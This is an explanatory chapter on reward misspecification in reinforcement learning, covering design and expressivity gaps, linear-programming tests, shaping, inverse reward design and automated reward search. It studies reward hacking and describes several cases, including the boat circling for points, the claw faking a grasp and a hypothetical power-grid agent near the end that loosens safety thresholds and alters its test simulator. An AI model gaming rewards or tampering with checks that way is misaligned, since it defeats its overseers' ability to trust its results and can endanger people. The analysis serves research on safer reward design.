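An *ontological* error uses the wrong quantity to capture a concept. Pan and colleagues rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes at a highway on-ramp. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it lengthened the average commute because the car on the ramp was stuck.

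A designer makes an error of *scope* by measuring the right thing over too small an area. When the traffic reward counted speed only near the merge, the true reward again fell abruptly as the policy networks grew.

Five of the nine flawed rewards lowered the true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors, and the single error of scope. These are too few cases to show which type is most dangerous, and Pan and colleagues planted the flaws themselves, so the experiment can't show how often designers make them. It does show that a flaw can look harmless with a weak agent and do harm with a stronger one. For example, an agent may find a way to raise the average speed of traffic without shortening commutes, even though the two goals seem the same.

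These were small agents from 2022, but flawed rewards are still in use. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the hand-written rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, yet both human raters found all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the researchers, so their judgment alone is weak evidence. But the researchers also programmed one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. In another simulation, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

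*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) classifies the errors differently, listing redundant terms, reward hacking, and disagreement with people's preferences. All three overlap with the sanity checks for driving.

### False beliefs about what the agent will do

Pan and colleagues describe how a flawed reward differs from a correct one. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) ask why a designer would write a flawed reward.

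In their account, a designer has expectations, such as which states the agent should reach or avoid, and uses beliefs about the environment and the agent to predict which policies a given reward would produce. If all the predicted policies meet the expectations, the reward is *human-sufficient*, meaning the designer thinks it will work. The reward is misspecified if, in the real environment, at least one optimal policy violates an expectation.

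The designer can therefore go wrong in several ways. They may have false beliefs about the environment. Even with true beliefs, they may mispredict which policy the reward will favor, as P25 apparently did. People are also bad at reasoning about probabilities, so a designer may predict the policy correctly but misjudge how often it will end up in a forbidden state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate false beliefs with an example of two switches. One takes the agent to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor believes the reverse. The supervisor therefore rewards the switch that leads to the unsafe state, and the agent ends up there. Rewarding the other switch would work, but the supervisor would reject that reward as obviously wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that in some cases no reward can both satisfy the designer and produce the desired behavior.

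The example depends on rewards being tied only to a state and an action. The agent takes no actions in the end states, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If the reward could also depend on the next state, the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state. That reward would look right to the supervisor and work whichever switch leads there. Designers need fewer correct beliefs to reward outcomes than to reward methods. For example, a reward for reaching the charger still works if the robot's wiring is mixed up.

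Mechergui and Sreedharan also used their account to build an algorithm that works out which states the designer might want the agent to reach or avoid, and queries the designer about any it can't classify. They tested it in five kinds of grid world with simulated users who had false beliefs about, for example, where the obstacles were. The algorithm needed between 1 and 15 questions on average, depending on the grid, and by construction it never returns a policy that violates an expectation. For comparison, they ran a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. This method asks no questions, and its policies violated between about one and six expectations on average. The researchers gave both methods the user's false beliefs, which a real system would have to discover.

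### Carelessness, haste and misunderstanding

A designer who leaves out a minus sign has a good reward in mind but types a different one, and would see the mistake on rereading the code. Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude such careless errors from their account and cite the study by Booth and colleagues as evidence that misspecification is common even without them.

Haste probably explains some of the errors in that study. Participants had an hour, and P28, after choosing three of the numbers, said of the fourth, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." But most participants tried more than one reward, about four on average, and half explicitly noted an error at least once before making a change. The researchers who wrote the driving rewards had far more time, and their rewards had similar flaws.

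Honest misunderstanding fits more of the evidence. A designer who thinks of a reward as a grade for each state can reread [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] many times without finding anything wrong, because they don't see how the reward ranks whole trajectories. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested this with 11 practitioners, who chose between ready-made rewards in Hungry Thirsty. When the practitioners could see a score for how closely each reward's ranking of trajectories matched a person's, their success rate rose by 41%, and they found the work less demanding. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

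Designers sometimes choose a flawed reward deliberately. They may keep the collision penalty low so that the agent learns to drive, or reward average speed because commute times are hard to measure, knowing that the reward is only a stand-in. This becomes a problem when someone later treats the stand-in as a statement of the task.

Expertise doesn't prevent these errors. It's harder to tell whether expertise reduces them, because Booth and colleagues had no group of novices for comparison. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to write rewards for simple robot tasks, such as carrying a suitcase across a room. In the main study, 53% of these rewards were wrong, and in two variants a third were. The match with the 53% in Hungry Thirsty is a coincidence. The robot tasks had no loops in which an agent could accumulate reward, so nobody could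 make P25's mistake.

The usual training also gives experts little help. Knox and colleagues point out that the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, spends only four paragraphs on how to design a reward when there is no known measure of performance. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

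## How can one tell which failure is at work?

Booth and colleagues could grade every reward in Hungry Thirsty because they started with a correct one. A designer whose agent misbehaves usually has only the reward and the behavior, which makes it hard to tell whether the designer made an error in designing the reward, the form of the reward can't express the task, or training failed.

### Ruling out a training failure

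In a small environment, the designer can compute the optimal policy for the written reward and compare it with what the agent does. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes this check as a classroom exercise in a grid world with pits. Ending a run in a pit is optimal only if the reward for it is above 7.774. When the researchers set it to 20, the optimal policy was to go to the nearest pit, and the agent learned to do so in all ten training runs. Below the threshold, an agent that ends up in a pit has failed to learn the optimal policy. The two cases look the same to an observer, and the researchers report that they first mistook a training failure for reward hacking.

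In most environments nobody can compute the optimal policy, but comparing two returns may be enough to identify the failure. If the bad behavior earns a higher return than a run that does the task properly, the reward favors the wrong behavior. If the proper run earns more, the agent has missed a better policy, and at least part of the failure comes from training.

*AI Finds A Way* describes a case in the video game Minecraft. By clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, an agent could make the item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it. One agent learned this trick and never got as far as making a pickaxe. Another, which had first learned to imitate the opening minutes of human games, crafted real items instead. The reward function was flawed, but the trick earns much less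 total reward than crafting real items, because it prevents the agent from reaching more valuable ones. So the first agent's problem was largely a training failure.

### Preferences as inequalities

If the reward itself favors the wrong behavior, Alice can write down her preferences as comparisons between pairs of policies or trajectories, marking one as better or both as equally good. She then looks for a reward of the permitted form that satisfies every comparison. If one exists, the bad reward was a design error; otherwise, no reward of that form can express her preferences.

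The self-driving car with the weak collision penalty is simple enough to check by hand. Let the reward be p points per 100 meters of progress minus c points for a collision, with no discounting. Alice wants a complete four-kilometer trip to beat staying parked, and staying parked to beat a crash halfway:

$$40p > 0, \qquad 0 > 20p - c$$

Any positive p works if c is greater than 20p, so the original choice of p = 1 and c = 10 was a design error. If the car had no collision sensor, the reward could depend only on progress, and the comparisons would become 40p > 0 and 0 > 20p. No p satisfies both, so Alice could not fix the ranking by adjusting p.

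### The algorithm

Abel and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for finite environments. It uses the same kind of discounted counts as the pump example, written here as ρ(s, a) for action a in state s. The value of a policy π is then

$$V_\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The environment and the policy determine the counts, so the rewards are the only unknowns, and each comparison is a linear equation or inequality in them. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under such constraints, can therefore settle whether a solution exists. If Alice wants all her acceptable policies to tie for the highest value, the algorithm works as follows:

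1. List the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the counts for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require every fringe policy to have a value that is lower by at least a margin ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, return those rewards. Otherwise, return "none".

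The margin rules out the trivial answer of zero reward everywhere, which makes all policies tie. The rewards also need bounds, such as 0 and 1, because otherwise doubling them would double the margin. For the looser sense of "express", the algorithm drops the third step and compares each fringe policy with every acceptable one.

Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work. With four states and three actions, a set of two acceptable policies leaves 79 unacceptable ones, but at most 16 of them are in the fringe. The shortcut rests on the policy improvement theorem, by which single-state changes lead from any policy to an optimal one without ever lowering the value. If all fringe policies have lower values than the acceptable ones, the optimal policies must be acceptable. A series of changes that starts from an unacceptable policy therefore has to pass through the fringe, so the starting policy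 is no better than some fringe policy. (Abel and colleagues bound the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, which would be 6 here. This omits the number of states, but their conclusion still holds.)

They also trained agents on a reward that the algorithm produced, in a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The task was a set of two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, both choose a safe direction and wait for a slip to carry the agent onward. Agents trained on the algorithm's reward quickly learned one of these policies. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behavior because it makes other policies optimal. The faster learning is unsurprising because Alice's list already contained the solution.

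### Three acceptable policies out of four

The verdict can depend on how Alice states her task. Suppose she installs an overflow pipe in her water tank, so that the pump may now run both day and night. Only "neither" remains unacceptable. Abel and colleagues use this task, in abstract form, to separate the two senses of "express". They number the policies by the action in each state, so with 1 for running and 2 for stopping, the acceptable policies are 11, 12 and 21. With γ = 0.9, the counts are:

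| Policy | Day, on | Day, off | Night, on | Night, off | Value if running earns 1 and stopping 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (11) | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 10 |
| Day only (12) | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Night only (21) | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Neither (22) | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |

First, suppose that the three acceptable policies must tie. "Both" and "day only" differ only at night, so a tie between them means that running and stopping earn the same at night. Similarly, a tie between "both" and "night only" means that running and stopping earn the same during the day. But then "neither" ties with them too, so the largest possible margin is zero and the algorithm returns "none".

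If each acceptable policy only has to beat "neither", a reward of 1 for running and 0 for stopping is enough. The smallest margin over "neither" is 4.74, and no other reward between 0 and 1 gives a larger one, because "night only" and "neither" differ only in what the pump does at night.

To diagnose a misbehaving agent, Alice should enter only the comparisons she would insist on. If she asked for an unnecessary tie between policies, she would conclude that the form of the reward is at fault and perhaps start adding memory to the pump, when a very simple reward would do. Abel and colleagues treat the tie as the standard case because it fits neatly into their orderings of policies, but Alice might be satisfied if just one acceptable policy beats all the unacceptable ones, since an agent that reaches the optimum will then behave well.

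| Task | All acceptable policies tie for best | Each beats every unacceptable one | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump: anything except "neither" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pump: exactly one of day and night | No | No | Yes |
| Robot: keep moving in the direction of the push | No | No | No |

Only a "no" in the last column implies an expressivity gap. The middle column matters when training may stop at an imperfect policy.

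### A proof that no reward exists

When no suitable reward exists, there is always a short proof of this. By a theorem Gyula Farkas published in 1902, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply some of them by positive numbers and add them up to get a contradiction, such as 0 > 0. For rewards, this happens when the counts cancel in the sum.

Take the pump's original task, to run in exactly one of the two periods. Among Alice's comparisons are "day only beats both" and "night only beats neither". Within each pair, the policies differ only at night, so the comparisons become

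$$\begin{aligned}
4.74\,\big[r(\text{night, off}) - r(\text{night, on})\big] &> 0\\
4.74\,\big[r(\text{night, on}) - r(\text{night, off})\big] &> 0
\end{aligned}$$

The left sides add up to zero. Such a set of comparisons is a *certificate* that the task is inexpressible, and anyone can verify it without rerunning the program. A certificate never needs more comparisons than the number of state-action pairs plus one. This limit is five for the pump and 13 for an environment with four states and three actions.

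The three-policy task has an equally short certificate if the acceptable policies must tie. If "both" ties with "day only", then running and stopping are equally good at night. This contradicts the requirement that "night only" beats "neither", which makes running better than stopping at night.

A certificate can also show what the form lacks. In the original task, whether the pump should run at night depends on whether it ran during the day, which the state does not record.

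In Miura's picture of policies as points, the certificate marks a place where the convex hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable policies meet. For the pump, this place corresponds to choosing "day only" or "night only" by coin toss, which gives the same average counts as choosing "both" or "neither" by coin toss. Every Markov reward therefore gives the two coin tosses the same value, although the first always keeps the tank at the right level and the second never does.

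Sometimes the certificate shows that the problem lies in Alice's preferences. If her ranking is cyclic, the comparisons cancel no matter what the reward may depend on, so a richer form of reward wouldn't help. The reward's form is the problem only if her comparisons are consistent with one another and the counts still cancel.

### What the test requires

Alice can compute the counts only if the environment is finite and she knows its transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues show that if she is unsure which of several environments the agent will face, she can combine the constraints from all of them in one program. A result of "none" may then be due only to her uncertainty, as in the example of the two rooms.

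She also has to list the policies she is comparing. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the length of this list, but the list can be very long. With four actions in each of nine cells, the robot has 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic, memoryless policies. In a five-by-five room it has about 10¹⁵. The fringe keeps the list short only if few policies are acceptable, and a loose task such as "reach the charger somehow" has a great many acceptable policies.

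Linear programming also depends on the freedom to set each reward to any number in a range. If only finitely many values are allowed, such as 0 and 1, Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for orderings of policies, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof translates logic puzzles into reward problems. Each true-or-false variable becomes an end state that must have a reward of 1 or 0. A condition such as "x or y or z" becomes an action that leads to one of three end states at random and has to beat an action that earns 0. A reward that satisfies all the comparisons would solve the puzzle. The agent in this construction makes only one decision, so the difficulty comes from the limit on the rewards rather than from a complicated environment. (A limit to ten weighted terms is harmless by comparison, since the values of policies are still linear in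 the weights.)

Finally, Alice's preferences must be settled. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their score for rewards may mislead designers if the preferences people state don't reflect what they really believe, and this test has the same weakness. A certificate offers some protection, because Alice can reread the few comparisons in it and check whether she means them.

When the full program is impractical, the designer can still look for proof of either failure. Two comparisons that no reward of the chosen form can satisfy together are enough to show that the form is at fault. The axioms of Bowling and colleagues suggest looking for two futures whose ranking flips depending on what came before. To show a design error, she needs to find a better reward of the same form.

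### Some documented cases

The table applies this last method to five well-known cases of reward hacking. The classification is original to this text. Four of the cases appear in *AI Finds A Way*. The Lego case comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which also discusses the boat and the claw.

| Case | What the agent did | Better reward over the same state | Verdict |
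|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared | Pay only for finishing ahead of the other boats | Design error |
| Lego block | Flipped the red block over instead of stacking it on the blue one | Also require the red block to be upright and aligned with the top of the blue one | Design error |
| StarCraft shields | Let enemy shields recover so that it could damage them again | Subtract a point for every shield point the enemy regains | Design error |
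| NetHack Oracle | Ate a mold that causes hallucinations and waited until a monster looked like the Oracle, a character it was supposed to find | Pay nothing while the player is hallucinating | Design error |
| Robot claw | Held its claw between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be grasping it | Pay for contact and lifting, if the reward may use the object's position | Depends on the state |

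In the boat race, the researchers used the game's own score as the reward, and the boat earned more by circling in the lagoon than it normally could by finishing the course. So the reward was at fault, however good the training was. The researchers could have rewarded each target only once, but the reward would then have needed a record of which targets the boat had already hit. A reward for finishing needs no such record, though it may be harder to learn from, which is a separate problem from rewarding the wrong behavior.

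The Lego reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block is upside down. The missing conditions that Krakovna and colleagues list all concern the blocks' current positions. The StarCraft agent received reward for damaging health or shields, and one enemy army's shields regenerate. With the correction, a cycle of damage and recovery adds nothing to the total reward.

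The claw case is harder to classify. The agent learned its reward from people who compared short video clips filmed from a single angle. The simulator's state included the positions of the claw and the object, so a better reward existed as a function of that state. But if a real grasp and a fake one look the same on screen, no function of the image can distinguish them, and the fault lies in the reward's form. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

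These verdicts are not good evidence that inexpressible tasks are rare. Most of the stories come from games and simulators, whose state contains nearly everything that matters to the task. Collectors of such stories also look for surprising behavior, so they are unlikely to include a robot that goes the right way in 70% of runs.

The verdicts also rely on hindsight. Each better reward blocks the exploit that the agent found but may allow others. The hallucination trick had not appeared with earlier algorithms, and the agent that found it seemed to succeed at the Oracle task 40% of the time until the researchers examined its behavior. *AI Finds A Way* recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

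The survey acknowledges that its distinction between flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments is fuzzy. In another StarCraft experiment, the agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their army. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, so the reward went up. The researchers changed the boundary rules, so the survey classifies the case as an environment problem. It notes that it would have classified the case as a reward problem if they had penalized the agents for the handover instead. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting the choice of training environment as part of specifying the task.

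The test in this section takes the environment as given, so the classification doesn't depend on which repair the researchers chose. The StarCraft case is a design error because a penalty for leaving the area could have been defined over the same state. A new reward isn't always the best repair, though. When an agent learned to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, it used magnetic coils intended for another purpose and put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A penalty for using those coils might have worked, but the researchers took them out of the agent's control instead.

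## How much does more careful design repair?

Careful design can only replace the written reward with a better one of the same form, so it can close the design gap but not the expressivity gap. Even with careful design, Alice's pushed robot can score at most 0.7.

Even the design gap is hard to close, as the participants in Hungry Thirsty found. Researchers have built several aids to help designers avoid different mistakes.

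### Hints that cancel out

Potential-based shaping lets a designer add hints that the agent has no reason to pursue for their own sake. The designer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, which rates how promising each state is, and adds the change in potential to the original reward r:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount, equally discounted, when it leaves. Over an endless trajectory, everything cancels except the potential of the start state:

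$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

All trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the whole ranking of trajectories stays the same, not only the top, as long as the trajectories share a distribution of start states.

In the nine-cell room, a reward of 1 for every step toward the charger favored a robot that steps back and forth forever. Suppose the designer instead sets the potential to minus the number of moves left, which is −4 at the start and 0 at the charger. With γ = 0.9, the first step toward the charger earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and stepping back earns 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6.

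| Robot | 1 per step toward the charger | Change in potential | Change in potential, plus 1 for arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the charger | 3.44 | 4.00 | 4.73 |
| Steps back and forth forever | 5.26 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The hints now give neither robot an advantage, and only the reward for arriving separates their scores. If runs end, the last state's potential remains in the total, so the designer has to give end states a potential of zero.

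Participant P25's reward of 0.3 for not being thirsty would have been harmless in this form. Without discounting, the agent would gain 0.3 by drinking, lose it when thirst returned, and gain nothing by standing at the water. The lane-change penalty in the driving papers doesn't have this form, because a car that changes lanes and returns is penalized twice.

Shaping preserves the ranking even when that ranking is wrong. If the collision penalty is too low, the shaped reward still ranks a crash above staying parked. For the same reason, shaping does not affect the expressivity gap.

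### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward can work everywhere the designer tried it and fail somewhere new. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot whose designer expects only dirt and grass. The designer rewards it for reaching a target and staying off the grass. When the robot comes across lava, which the designer never considered, it drives straight through.

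Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose a reward is a list of weights w on features of a trajectory, such as the number of steps on each type of terrain. Let w\* be the true weights, w̃ the written ones and M̃ the training environment. The robot first works out φ̃, the average feature counts it would produce by optimizing w̃ in M̃. It then assumes that a designer is more likely to write rewards that lead to good behavior there:

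$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

The number β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some candidate w is the true reward:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward. Z̃(w) sums the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written, so high ratings for every possible behavior don't make a candidate more probable.

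The training environment contains no lava, so the count of lava steps is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the numerator and Z̃, and the robot doesn't learn whether lava is good, bad or neutral. The robot then samples several candidate rewards from the resulting distribution and plans for the worst of them, which leads it around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where 5% of the test cells were lava. Robots that used the inference largely avoided the lava, while robots that took the reward literally often drove into it. The method also worked when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per cell and no label for lava. It did worse when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

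Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. And the method works only if the true reward lies close to one of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no set of weights would come close. That would be an expressivity gap, which the inference can't repair.

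Inverse reward design also relies on the designer's reward working in the training environment. P25's reward led to endless drinking in the grid P25 wrote it for, and the method would treat that drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted. So the method helps with situations the designer didn't foresee, but it can mislead when the designer misjudges what a reward will do.

### Finding the failures before deployment

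He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same inference to help the designer find failures early. Their method works in a loop:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a few starting environments.
2. The program infers which true rewards are plausible, given that reward and those environments.
3. It searches a large collection of environments for the one where the designer's next answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.
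4. The designer revises the reward so that the robot behaves well there too.
5. The program updates its estimate and returns to the third step.

For example, collision penalties of 10 and 100 may lead to the same driving on an empty road, so a test there can't distinguish them, but a test with a narrow gap in traffic might. In a variant of the fourth step, the designer writes a reward for the new environment alone, which earlier research found to be easier.

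He and Dragan tried the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane past other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, whose true reward they knew, the car's behavior in unseen environments improved faster when the method chose the tests. They also ran a study with robotics experts and report that the method uncovered harder test scenarios and sped up the design process. The method works best if the collection of environments covers everything the car will later encounter, which requires a good simulator.

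He and Dragan assume that some reward in the chosen space produces the desired behavior in every environment. This assumption would be false if Alice used their method for her pushed robot with rewards over positions only. A test with a push from the left would lead her to reward moves to the right, and a test with a push from below would lead her to reward upward moves. Her revisions would never settle, which might at least make her suspect the form of the reward. The method lets designers add features along the way, but doing so changes the form of the reward.

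### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The score that Muslimani and colleagues gave their practitioners checks, for each pair of trajectories a person has ranked, whether the reward agrees. (The pairs can also include lotteries over trajectories.) The formula is:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

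In the driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash, which has an average return of 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The reward and most people agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The designer can fix the mismatched pair by lowering the crash's return below −90, which brings the gamble's average below 0.

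Before choosing between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Without the score, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and over half of them did no better than chance. The score raised the overall rate to 93%, and a plot of the rankings raised it only to 95%.

These conditions were favorable. The "expert" ranking was based on the task's true measure, steps without hunger, so it contained no mistakes. Participants didn't have to write any rewards, and the time needed to produce a ranking wasn't counted. The score also weights all pairs equally, so ranking a crash too high can lower a reward's score as little as a trivial disagreement does.

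A low score doesn't show whether the task is inexpressible or the designer made an error. In Alice's original pump task, "day only" and "night only" should both rank above "both" and "neither". Whenever a reward gets one of these four comparisons right, it gets another wrong, so any reward that doesn't tie all four policies scores exactly 0. Alice could revise her reward for weeks without improving its score, but she could learn at once from the linear program that no improvement is possible.

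### Automating the effort

If careful design is mostly trial and error, a machine can do far more of it than a person. Recent systems have a language model write several rewards as code, train an agent on each, and use the results to write better ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that compares these systems under the same conditions.

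The researchers compared six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. In each search, a language model wrote eight rewards per round for five rounds, except with CARD, where it wrote one per round. REvolve did best overall, and no other method was consistently ahead of the rest.

They then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each agent that earned the most under its own reward during training
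- summarizing the feedback to the language model
- selecting rewards by whether agents succeed at the task
- giving the language model a history of four turns

None of the four is advice about what a good reward contains. Adding reward-engineering tips or the environment's source code to the prompt had no clear benefit. Two new methods built from a handful of simple choices ranked first and second across the 21 tasks.

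More search didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference rewards supplied with the benchmarks. For four methods on ten tasks, the researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. Closeness to the reference also didn't predict how well the agents performed. Part of the gain may therefore come from rewards that are easier to learn from, which would reduce the loss from training without narrowing the design gap. The evidence is indirect, though, because a reference reward is also somebody's attempt to describe the task.

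The walking and crawling robots of HumanoidBench show how flawed a reference reward can be. Of the 67 learned policies, the nine with the highest reference rewards all looked unnatural to the raters. Most of the methods used the reference reward to select their own rewards on this benchmark, which moved the designer's problem from the reward to the measure that selects it. Extra search therefore made the methods better at satisfying a faulty measure.

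Some of these failures are design errors that more effort could fix. For the scripted robot that hops while facing backwards, a designer can add a reward term for direction, since the simulator tracks which way the robot faces. The robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm is an even clearer case, because the contact force was available and the benchmark includes a separate reward for human preferences, on which that policy scored poorly.

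A natural walk is harder to specify. People easily recognize an unnatural walk, since 70 of 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, but nobody has a short formula for a natural one. A designer can penalize facing backwards, then flailing, then rocking in place, and still not know what the next agent will do.

### Rewards that are too long to write

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call this difficulty *specification uncertainty*. They assume that people could write down their preferences as a program if they had enough time, but that people don't know beforehand which program it would be. This differs from *empirical uncertainty*, which is ignorance of facts about the world. A designer could know everything about walking robots and still need years to write down what counts as a natural walk.

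*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same three researchers, estimates how much a designer would have to write. An outcome here is everything that happens, such as all the prompts, data and logs a coding agent will ever see. The true reward r\* gives every outcome a number, and the designer supplies a proxy r̂. The theorem states how many bits of information about r\* the proxy must carry if average performance is to reach a safety threshold V†:

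$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}\big(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)\Big)$$

In the first factor, p_att(o) is the chance that a capable agent can bring about outcome o, averaged over the environments it might face. In the second, V̄ is the average true reward when an agent optimizes a goal unrelated to anyone's preferences, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward. The term d_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability V† to one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2.

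The theorem has four main conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, without knowing what the environment makes possible.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the best policy for the proxy.
- Whether an outcome is good is unrelated to whether the agent can bring it about.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.

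The first factor can be explained with an agent that can reach only one outcome in a billion. If the designer rates a single safe outcome as the best, the agent almost certainly can't reach it and will choose something else. If all outcomes are sorted at random into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be reachable, the agent will aim for the highest-rated outcome in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in most of them. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help identify the safe ones in another, so the designer has to supply the information for each group separately.

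With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, the second factor is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. A person's choice between two trajectories conveys at most one bit, so providing that much information would take over two billion choices. The paper's estimate for a coding agent is millions or billions of terabytes, because describing one outcome might take terabytes.

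That estimate is probably too high. A full description of an outcome includes many details that nobody cares about, whereas the second factor measures only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. That factor also grows slowly. Lowering 0.01 to 0.0001 adds only 3.3 bits. Everything that informs the proxy about human preferences counts toward the total, so 290 megabytes is not much if the proxy comes from a model trained on human writing.

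The fourth condition is the least realistic. Taken literally, it means that a general rule such as "keep the power on" is useless. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes into clusters whose members all have the same true reward. The first factor then depends on the chance of reaching a cluster. The paper argues that this chance may be as small as the chance of reaching a single outcome, since similar outcomes tend to be reachable together. But that requires the outcomes in a cluster to be almost always reachable or unreachable together. If a cluster contains 1,000 outcomes, and each is independently reachable with a chance of one in 1,000, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the first factor falls from 1,000 to 1.6.

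Marklund and colleagues have also revised their definition of catastrophe. They now consider the one in an early version of the paper problematic because it relied on what an agent with an unrelated goal would probably achieve. The new definition uses the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences as its benchmark. In the building game Minecraft, this could be a world of random blocks where a city used to be.

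The theorem is best read as a warning about capable agents and fixed rewards. It does not give a reliable figure for how long a safe reward must be.

### Is it still the designer's error?

In the paper's example, an agent maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator to keep passing the tests, and a blackout becomes much more likely.

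This can reasonably be called a design error, because the designer could have penalized changes to the thresholds and the simulator. According to the paper, designers can usually patch a failure once they know about it. An adequate reward exists by assumption, so the expressivity gap is zero.

The loss in the theorem comes mainly from not knowing what the agent will be able to do, so it belongs in the design gap. A designer who knew which outcomes the agent could reach would only need to single out one safe outcome among them, and could do without the other 999,999,999 groups. Defining the permitted form as "any reward short enough for a person to write" might turn the loss into an expressivity gap, but foresight can't shrink an expressivity gap, and in the theorem it makes an enormous difference.

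The word "error" still fits badly because it suggests that a more careful designer would have succeeded. Under the theorem's conditions, a careful designer rules out more failures than a careless one, but both end up below the threshold. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with contracts applies here, since people don't blame a lawyer for failing to list every contingency.

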